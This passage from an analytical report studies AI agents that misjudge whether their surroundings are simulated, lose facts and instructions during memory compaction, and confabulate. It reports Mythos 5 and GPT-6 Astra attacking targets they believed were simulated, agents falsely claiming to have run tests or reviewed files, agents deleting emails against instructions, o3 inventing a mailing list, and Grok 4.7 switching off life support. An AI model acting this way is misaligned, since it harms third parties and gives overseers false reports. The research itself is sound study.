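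Part of the error came from the agent's compaction summaries, which contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so after each compaction the agent read its own mistake back as established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues rewrote a summary in neutral language, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

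Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In some answers it treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of a well-made simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

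The Institute then tested eight models on 100 fully simulated security exercises, in which another model wrote the results of their tool calls. In a majority of transcripts, most models considered whether internet services were simulated. They often stated at one point that the services were real and at another that they were simulated. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 reasons that no exercise could have a genuine GitHub certificate, so it must be talking to the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In another, it concludes that this "GitHub" is inventing its data on the spot.

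The second conclusion was the correct one. Every model except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced more statements that the services were real than that they were simulated, so the usual error in these tests was to mistake simulated services for real ones.

GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Astra was right, but not always for good reasons. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, checked the flaws it had reported. Some were real, such as a bug in a web page, but others did not exist. For example, one file's digital fingerprint had the correct 64 characters, but Astra counted 63 and took this as a sign that the file was synthetic. The same miscount on a real system would have given Astra a reason to believe that the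 system was fake.

During a run, Astra often called the same target real at some points and simulated at others, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. It often wrote that it should treat the effects of its actions as real, but it didn't consistently hold back afterward.

Astra was no more reliable about who it was talking to. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked the user for permission in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs it took that reply as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

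Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the Institute's simulated runs and Astra in 32%, while no other model did so in more than 8%. These figures are hard to compare because Astra usually knew that its surroundings were fake, which may have made it less careful, and the newest Claude models often suspected an alignment test, which may have made them more careful. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real. They recommend that testers still take bad behavior seriously when a model says it is in a simulation, since models also said this in real settings during the incidents.

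### What gives a simulation away

The clues can be in the environment or in the task. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, collected several of the first kind while building a simulated lunar base, where agents ran the life-support systems for a crew of four. The agents noticed that:

- equipment readings were zero on the first shift, from which one agent concluded that the simulation "has not ticked";
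- sensor timestamps counted up from zero;
- two readings taken one after the other had the same timestamp;
- the crew had placeholder names;
- the sensor names and style of reporting matched a known simulator.

Habdank fixed these problems, for example by running the base for 24 simulated hours before the agent took over and by making the clock advance with each tool call. The agents then almost stopped mentioning a simulation in their written reports, but some still did so in their reasoning. Before anything unusual had happened, Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, used words such as "simulation" there in 75% of episodes, compared with 8% for its predecessor, Grok 4.6. A developer who reads only an agent's reports could easily miss what the agent thinks its surroundings are.

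Recognizing the simulation made no clear difference to how the agents behaved. In Habdank's experiment, the agent received messages meant to persuade it to switch off life support. When the system prompt presented the messages as the agent's official assignment, Grok 4.7 switched off life support in all six episodes, after mentioning a simulation in five of them. When the prompt presented them as coming from a peer, Grok 4.7 also mentioned a simulation in five of six episodes but never switched anything off.

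GPT-6 Astra used these words in only 1 of 33 episodes on the lunar base, although it nearly always detected the Institute's simulations. The measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that detection depends heavily on the setting. The Institute's tool results came from another language model, which makes mistakes that a physics program doesn't.

A task can make a model suspect a test even when the environment is flawless. While developing *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, Alt found that models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary jobs before the hazard. Souly, Kirk and colleagues found that when the tasks were the same, models released in 2025 could barely tell real coding sessions from simulated ones. The best model picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The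 models did better when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

Models also sometimes mistake ordinary use for a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of standard test and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. These false alarms came largely from conversations in which users were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments. The informal tests hardly count as errors, since those users really were testing the model.

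Even a false positive rate of 5.38% would make most positive verdicts wrong if tests were rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Out of 100,000 conversations, the model would identify about 99 of the 100 tests and wrongly flag about 5,375 real conversations. More than 98% of the conversations it flagged as tests would be real.

Such suspicions rarely appear unprompted in models' reasoning. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate may be higher for agents doing longer work, since Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal traffic.

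### "Most of my past tasks were simulated, so this one probably is"

An agent that knows how companies train models might argue as follows:

1. Most of the tasks that models like me have worked on were simulated.
2. This task is a typical one.
3. If the task is simulated, so is everything I can reach from it.
4. I can treat something as simulated if it probably is.

The claim about past tasks may be true of training. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulations or don't involve the real world, though it gives no proportion. But an agent can't remember those tasks, so it can't count them. Once a company releases a model, most of its work probably comes from real users, so a count that includes that work could show that most tasks were real.

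Whether this task is typical depends on what one compares it with, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Anthropic's incidents are a good test because they happened in exercises, and nearly all such exercises stay isolated from real outside systems. Its first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into a real outside system, or about one in 23,500. An agent starting an exercise would be right to think its assigned target was almost certainly simulated.

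But an agent that comes across thousands of working websites is no longer in a typical exercise. It should compare its situation with other exercises in which an agent found the same thing. Starting from one in 23,500, the probability that the internet is real rises above 1% if the evidence is about 240 times likelier on the real internet than in a sealed exercise. Working copies of thousands of unrelated sites could well meet that standard, because few designers would bother to build them. (One in 23,500 is also too low as a starting point, since some agents may have reached the internet without breaking into anything.)

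Mythos 5 correctly believed that its exercise, including the company it had to attack, was simulated. But it wrongly assumed that everything else it could reach, including the public internet, was simulated too. An agent has to ask again whether each new system it meets is real, just as an actor in a street scene can't assume that every passerby is an extra.

### How sure an agent needs to be

That leaves the idea that "probably simulated" is good enough, and here the stakes matter more than the odds. Suppose that an action brings a benefit $b$ whether or not the surroundings are real, and causes harm $h$ if they are. If the probability that they are real is $p$, the expected value of acting is

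$$b - p\,h$$

Doing nothing is worth zero, so acting is wrong once

$$p > \frac{b}{h}$$

Suppose completing an exercise has a benefit of 1 and breaking into a stranger's computer has a harm of 100. For an agent that is 95% confident that it is in a simulation, $p = 0.05$, and the expected value of acting is $1 - 100 \times 0.05 = -4$. The expected value is positive only if $p$ is below 1%, which means the agent must be more than 99% confident that it is in a simulation.

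Mythos 5 had a very similar conversation with Anthropic's researchers. When they asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. They then asked why it was going ahead when it had said it wouldn't do this to a real target. Mythos 5 replied that the 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less, though it had found no new evidence. At a harm of 100, even 1.5% is too high to justify the action. In cases where Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

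An agent can never be completely certain of anything, but this rule wouldn't paralyze it, because most actions could do little harm even if everything were real. Reading a public web page has an $h$ close to zero, so the agent can do it at any value of $p$. The rule only restricts actions whose possible harm is many times their benefit.

An agent can also check first. With $p = 0.05$, a perfect check followed by action only in a simulation would be worth 0.95, minus the cost of checking. But the internal research model's check was far from perfect, since it mistook the real internet for a simulation in 75% of replays. If a check always recognizes a simulation but makes that mistake three times out of four, the agent acts in 98.75% of cases, and in 3.75% of cases it does real harm:

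$$0.9875 \times 1 - 0.0375 \times 100 \approx -2.8$$

This is a little better than acting without a check but still much worse than stopping. When Anthropic replayed the run with a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, the internal research model used it every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

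## Misremembering its own actions

Mythos 5 reread its own guess about "personas" in its summaries and treated it as a fact. An agent can make the same mistake about its own actions, because its only record of its past is the text of its recent history, summaries and notes.

Suppose a customer service agent has to refund $40 on Monday. By Thursday, its record could be wrong in several ways:

- The scaffold has cut off Monday's messages, so the agent pays the refund twice.
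- A summary has left out the refund or changed it to $400.
- The payment failed, but the agent's notes list it as done because the agent had planned it.
- The customer wrote that someone had approved a refund, and the agent remembers approving it.
- Nothing in the record explains the refund, so the agent makes up a likely reason when its manager asks.

Source confusion is an error about where information came from, such as mistaking a plan for an action or someone else's words for one's own. The idea comes from research on human memory. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) explains the main theory in that field, which is that people infer a memory's source from clues such as its sensory detail. A language model has to rely on other clues, such as the label that shows who wrote a message, and summarizing the conversation can easily remove them.

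### What drops out of the record

Agents can forget what they were told when old text is cut from their history. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), models from the GPT-5 family received five constraints that later fell outside a short window of history. Models with no way to save the constraints recalled none of them in any of forty runs, even when they knew that the window was short.

An agent that forgets in this way can notice the gap and avoid forming a false belief. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. Claude then answered 40% of questions about the facts correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 60%. A false belief is more likely when the agent's summary looks complete.

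*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction typically removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and that what survives can differ from one attempt to the next. Most researchers who measure the loss look at instructions, which are easy to check for. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed instructions through long programming tasks and real coding sessions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions into long conversations and checked the summaries for them.

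| Study | What the summary should have kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana | 20 project rules from an 88-turn conversation | 91% after one compaction, 62% after two, 46% after three |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating on a programming task | 69% after one, 36% after ten |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions | 81% after one |
| Wang and colleagues | One instruction in about 100,000 tokens of other text | 17% after one, on average |

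The low figure from Wang and colleagues comes mostly from smaller open models and from cruder methods that kept nothing. The conversations they used also had little to do with the instruction, and in one setting they joined about 128 unrelated chats together. Results still differ greatly between models. In each summary, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules that Salle and colleagues tracked, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51.

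In the real coding sessions, summaries also dropped 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6% of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to find out what it is building, but the files don't show what the user told it not to do. If that is right, an agent should remember work that leaves a file behind better than a promise it made in a chat or a decision not to do something.

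A summary can also change the information it keeps. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction to wait. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent was wrong about what the user had asked for. By this report's definition, that agent wasn't disoriented if the summary was all it had. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so forgetting wasn't the only cause.

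### Plans and reports

Coding agents often state a plan, do the work, and then write a report for the user. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared all three in a collection of 5,851 real sessions. They sorted planned steps, actions and claims into six types, such as reading and writing, and measured whether a report resembled the plan or the log more closely:

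$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P) - \mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here $R$ is the report, $P$ the plan and $L$ the log, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two of them share in the same order. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The score tended to be higher the further an agent strayed from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55.

Part of that correlation is built into the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the score can't be above zero. Scores for agents that stray can be, so scores would rise somewhat with straying even if reports didn't tend to drift toward the plan. But most of the sessions that strayed furthest had positive scores, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

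One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the last command in its log only checks what has changed. Running tests and pushing changes normally come at the end of such a job, and the agents may have believed that they had done them.

False reports of this sort are common, but many may not be memory errors. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, across 1,140 runs. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (68%). In 409 of those they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 213 they didn't mention the unopened files. Agents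 that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

The files were small enough to fit in each model's context window, so lost history is a poor explanation. An agent could still have lost track of which files it had opened, or it could have written the kind of report that users like. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their measure. One way to distinguish these two explanations would be to ask each agent, right after its report, which files it had never opened. An agent that listed them correctly would not have lost track of what it had opened.

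Users run into the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 10.3% of the user reports it studied, 679 in all, as cases in which an agent misdescribed its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, though it had reported changing it. People mostly post about agents that go wrong, so the 10.3% figure isn't an estimate of how often agents misdescribe their actions.

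### Who said what

An agent that mistakes its own words for the user's may treat a guess as an instruction. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested for this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a task from research on human memory. They gave pairs of words to six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. For some pairs, the user gave both words and the model repeated the second. For others, the model came up with the second word itself. The model then had to say where each second word had come from.

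When asked immediately whether a word came from them or the user, the models recognized their own words every time. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they recognized 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's, for an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. In this case, they mostly answered that the word came from the user. One version of Gemma 3 attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs.

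Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both figures to about 57% and left the average unchanged. On the whole, the feedback changed which answer they preferred without making them better at telling the difference. Their confidence didn't predict whether they were right.

These are small or older models, and the task is harder than it sounds because the models had written every second word themselves, even those they were only repeating. There appears to be no similar test of the current Claude or GPT models. The tests used only 20 or 40 trials, so the mistake doesn't require a long run.

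Agents that work in groups have more sources to mix up. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that Claude Opus 5 may pass on its helper agents' reports without verifying them. Some experimental systems link one model's internal memory to another's without any text in between. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), a Qwen model reported an inserted memory in 96% of answers when there was one and in 1% when there wasn't. Even after a change that led it to name its own priority correctly 95% of the time, it still had trouble identifying its partner's.

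### Filling a gap

Claudius's false memory of a conversation with Sarah has no apparent source. A better-studied example dates from April 2025, when the research lab Transluce examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it said it had run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT. When users objected, it tended to defend the story with more details.

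Transluce suggested that missing text was part of the cause. OpenAI's reasoning models did not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, o3 no longer had a record of it. The truthful reply would have been that it couldn't tell. But people who write about programming very often say that they ran the code, so a model trained on their writing is likely to say that it did too.

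This doesn't explain why Claude admitted to the gaps in its drug facts. Perhaps a missing measurement is easier to notice than a missing action. A question about one drug has a single answer, which the summary either contains or doesn't, but many accounts of how someone solved a problem will sound right. The two models were also trained differently, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that is the reason.

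This kind of false memory can also stop an agent from acting. The robot agents in *From Language to Action* (2026) sometimes refused a task they had not started because they believed they had already completed it.

### Why a written error lasts

A false statement does little harm if nobody reads it again, but an agent rereads an error in its summaries or notes whenever it consults them, and the error looks just like the true entries. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the stored records of an assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations. In 133 cases, they replaced a correct detail with a plausible wrong one. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts.

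By the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong details were still in memory. The assistant answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the control, and it cited the altered record as evidence in 97% of those wrong answers. Deleting the detail caused fewer errors, with 28% of answers wrong, compared with 3% in the control. A wrong detail added 68 percentage points to the failure rate when no other record contained the correct one, but only 10 points when another source did.

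The assistant often failed to catch errors when it checked its memory against itself. When it reviewed its own answers without being told which were wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong detail. Jiang and colleagues propose rewriting a bad record from the original conversation, but the assistant first has to suspect that the record is wrong.

An error in memory can also lead an agent to produce evidence that seems to support it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in memory shapes an agent's actions, and how the agent then infers the same rule from the results. For example, an agent might wrongly note that the upload button is broken. It then stops pressing the button, so it never records a successful upload, and it repeats in its next summary that uploads don't work.

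Small risks add up over a long run. Suppose each compaction has a 2% chance of corrupting a particular fact, and nothing ever repairs it. The chance that the fact is corrupt after 50 compactions is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. This assumes independence, which here means that a fact that has survived 49 compactions still faces the same 2% risk at the fiftieth. In practice some facts are probably much safer than others. If half of all facts face a 4% risk each time and the other half face none, the average risk at the first compaction is still 2%, but only about 44% of facts are corrupt after 50.

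The results from Salle and colleagues show the same pattern. The first summary dropped about 31% of the rules, but 36% still remained after ten summaries. If every summary had dropped 31% of what was left, only about 3% would have remained. Some rules, or some models' summaries, are evidently much more durable than others.

The calculation also assumes that each summary is based on the previous one. If the scaffold writes every summary from the original log, an error in one doesn't pass to the next, and the chance that the current summary is wrong stays at 2%. The chance that at least one of the 50 summaries was wrong is still 64%, and the agent may have acted on an error in the meantime. As a compromise that takes less compute, the scaffold can return to the log after every tenth compaction. The chance that the current summary is wrong then climbs to about 18% before each return and falls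 back afterwards.

A log only helps if the agent reads the right part of it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where the file was. This didn't improve any model's results, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate list of the user's instructions, which the scaffold attached to every summary, and more than 90% of the instructions survived. A similar list could work for important actions, such as payments, if the scaffold recorded them itself.

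Another option is to check a memory before saving it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested this on 391 real entries by comparing each with the history available at the time. Some models kept more true entries when they looked at more of the history, but they still didn't reliably reject unsupported ones.

### How false beliefs spread between agents

Other agents might be expected to catch such errors, but they can also adopt them. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a group of agents had argued for a wrong answer. In a further condition, the model summarized the discussion and answered later using only its summary. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of the models:

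| Model | Alone | Right after the discussion | Later, from its own summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 36% | 14% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 29% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 50% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 70% | 88% |

Summarizing weakened the group's influence on 12 of the 13 models, but only GPT-5 returned to its starting level. The questions were about the world, so a model could use its training to resist. A false belief about the agents' shared past should be harder to resist, because training contains nothing about what a particular group of agents did. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) adds that agents may remember and repost a false claim, which can keep it circulating after whoever made it up has left.

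In AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents from several companies each have a computer, an email account and a saved memory, and share a group chat. In 2025, while the agents were organizing an event, o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people that didn't exist. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and Sonnet responded by creating an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them the contacts had never existed.

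*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. It also says that the belief spread through the shared files without any message, but o3 had told Sonnet about the list, so the files can't have been the only way it spread. The file probably mattered because it outlasted the conversation and its name gave no hint that an agent had created it by mistake. The paper recommends marking which files someone has verified, which would have helped here. The Village eventually removed o3 after months of false information.

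### The Geminis in AI Village

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village in April 2025 and was still there in late 2026, after more than 2,000 active hours. Few agents have a longer public history, but much of what people say about Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is interpretation. Some of the most striking stories come from *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz. They are regular viewers with no connection to the project, and they call the article neither rigorous nor scientific.

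In one of their stories, the Village's director told the agents that the software bugs they kept reporting were mostly their own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. Gemini then wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through careful testing, and it didn't mention the director.

Kozobarich and Horwitz say that Gemini rewrote the event. It may simply have kept the result of a test it had asked for and left out the remark that prompted the test, as a short summary might. Either way, the note gave the wrong source for the correction. An agent that remembers finding its own mistakes has less reason to listen when a person next points one out.

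They also report what they call a collective hallucination, in which the agents agreed that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. They don't quote the agents' messages, so it is hard to tell whether the agents made this up or had lost the staff's messages from their memories. The agents' agreement is weak evidence for either explanation, because one agent may have made the claim and the others repeated it. Searching the Village's logs for those two months could settle whether the staff had spoken to them.

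The best-documented case is Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in an enemy. In 2026 it wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which claimed proof that an intelligent adversary was working through its computer. AI Village's staff think the problems were mostly Gemini's own misclicks. Their article *Saving Gemini* describes how, in mid-2026, they asked the other agents to help. Two Claude Opus agents suggested that Gemini might be wrong. Gemini prepared to take down its firewall, and two GPT models urged it not to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it that there was no adversary. Gemini left the firewall alone, stopped using some outdated tools, and found that everything worked. It accepted the correction nine minutes after the effort began.

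The messages and saved memory are on record, and the memory still contained the correction a week later. Describing the exchange as therapy is the staff's interpretation. It is unclear whether the other agents' arguments led to the correction, because Gemini also saw its computer working normally after it followed their advice. Restarting Gemini from just before the conversation, with only the arguments or only the working computer in separate runs, would show which mattered more.

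A week is also a short time for an agent like this. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe an earlier correction, on day 252 of the Village, after which Gemini wrote in its memory that its theories about a broken system were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes." By mid-2026 it nonetheless believed in an adversary. AI Village reports that after the nine-minute conversation, Gemini returned to its assigned goals but now blamed its failures on bugs. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile from late 2026, says that Gemini retracted the manifesto but the retraction "didn't hold for long". That summary, written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, carries a warning that it may contain errors and doesn't say when the belief returned.

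An agent can revise a correction in its notes as easily as it revised the original mistake. Notes also preserve whatever someone asks the agent to remember. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, when a stranger sent Claude Opus 4.5 a line of poetry and said it was extremely important, the agent saved it to memory under the heading "CRITICAL".

Gemini has also confused who said what. AI Digest reports that Gemini once denounced an "unauthorized" fake version of its online novel that turned out to be its own work. In November 2026, during a project that required explicit permission to publish, it announced that it had the go-ahead. After checking the logs, it admitted that it had "acted on a GO that was not directed at me."

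## Inventing explanations for odd circumstances

When something in an agent's record is missing or doesn't make sense, the agent often makes up an explanation. Claudius explained its claim to be human as an April Fool's joke, and Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its own misclicks on an adversary. People who run agents need to know whether such an agent is confused or lying, because correct information can help a confused agent but does little for a lying one, which already has it.

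### What counts as confabulation

Confabulation is a false account of oneself or one's circumstances, given to fill a gap, without intent to deceive. Suppose a shopkeeping agent has ordered 40 lemons, and its manager asks why.

- The agent confabulates if its record no longer shows the reason, and it answers that a customer asked for them and carries on as if that were so.
- It lies if its notes show that it typed 40 by mistake for 4, and it still answers that a customer asked for them.
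- It guesses if it says that a customer may have asked, but that it has no record of it.
- It jokes if it says it is worried about scurvy, then gives the real reason.
- It role-plays if the manager has asked it to answer as a ship's captain, and the captain is worried about scurvy.

Here, an agent intends to deceive if it relies on the truth in its own reasoning or planning while telling someone else something different. The delivery agent did this when it promised a parcel for the next day but set its own reminder for Thursday.

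Some false statements fall between confabulation and lying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily work out. Sometimes it gave an answer and said it had done the calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one in the model's internal activity. Anthropic calls this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of saying something without caring whether it is true. It differs from lying because the speaker doesn't know the truth and so isn't hiding it, and from confabulation because the speaker doesn't rely on the story.

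### How people explain their own choices

People also give false reasons for what they do. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported asking 52 passersby which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

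In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorizing the pairs raised the share of students who gave the related answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

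These experiments show that people as a group left out a cause, but not that any particular person was wrong. About half of the students who gave a related answer would have given it anyway, so someone who credited their mother may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this kind of problem. They also acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings study against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

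A later experiment identified individuals who gave false reasons for their choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). This failure to notice is known as choice blindness. When they missed a swap, their reasons were as confident and detailed as those they gave for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they made their original choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, which suggests that they still remembered something of it.

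Split-brain patients are the closest human parallel to an agent with missing history. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the main connection between the hemispheres of these patients' brains, and usually only the left hemisphere can speak. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes showing a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. When the researchers asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research, describes a patient who stood up in response to a written command that only his right hemisphere had seen, then explained that he needed to stretch.

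An agent that has lost the record of its reasons in compaction is in a similar position. It can see what it did but not why, and it can easily come up with a plausible reason. This similarity doesn't show that models and brains produce such reasons by the same process. Unlike with the patient's left hemisphere, a developer who has kept the log can put the missing text back in the agent's context window and ask again.

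### What a model can tell about its own workings

When a model is asked why it did something, it produces a plausible explanation from its context and its training. It may have no access to the actual cause, even if it acted only a moment ago. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. Nothing suggests that the model could have described the real process, so this is a clear case of confabulation.

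Anthropic also found a mechanism that may make such inventions more likely. By default, Claude responds to a question by saying that it doesn't have enough information, but recognizing a familiar subject turns this response off. When the researchers activated the internal signal for a known answer, Claude answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess. This can also happen without intervention when a model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Perhaps an agent's own work has a similar effect. An agent that has written about lemons all week may treat a question about them as one it can answer, even if it has lost the relevant message. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents during long runs.

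*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) showed that models have some access to their earlier internal states. The researchers gave Claude an ordinary sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote Claude's reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word, it usually said the word was an accident.

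Next they made it look, internally, as if Claude had been about to say "bread". A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. To find a pattern for bread, the researchers recorded the activations just before Claude answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a(\text{bread}) - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}$$

They added this pattern to Claude's activations at a point before the planted reply and asked the same question. Claude then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one example, it began to give a reason, recognized that it was bizarre, and backed away from it.

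The researchers repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The pattern did not have a similar effect when they added it only after the planted reply, while Claude read the question about it. So Claude seems to have checked whether its earlier activations fit the reply, rather than accepting any word that was currently active. Its answer about whether it meant the word therefore had some basis, although the researchers had tampered with those activations. But the reason it gave for thinking of bread was unfounded, because the real cause was the added pattern.

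This ability is limited. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In a separate test, the researchers asked Claude directly whether it noticed an injected thought, and Opus 4.1 detected and named the thought only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. Activations also can't replace a written record. The model computes them from the text in its context window, so once compaction has removed the text of a decision, the model can't consult the activations that went with it.

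A later paper, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, tested whether models recognize replies that someone else has written for them. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of inserted replies that went against its preferences, and it never mislabeled a genuine reply as inserted. Models often returned to their usual position without mentioning that anything was wrong. An agent can therefore correct its behavior after reading a false history without leaving a comment that would alert its developer.

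Models are worse at describing their general habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between what models said about themselves and how they behaved on nine measures. Predicting a model's behavior from that of other models gave a correlation of 0.53. Even when a model had a record of its own past behavior, its predictions of its behavior had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside analyst with the same record. Nisbett and Wilson had found something similar in people. In their study, a passage from a novel made no detectable difference to the story's emotional impact, but students who had read the passage said it increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. Both groups were probably relying on the same common-sense theory.

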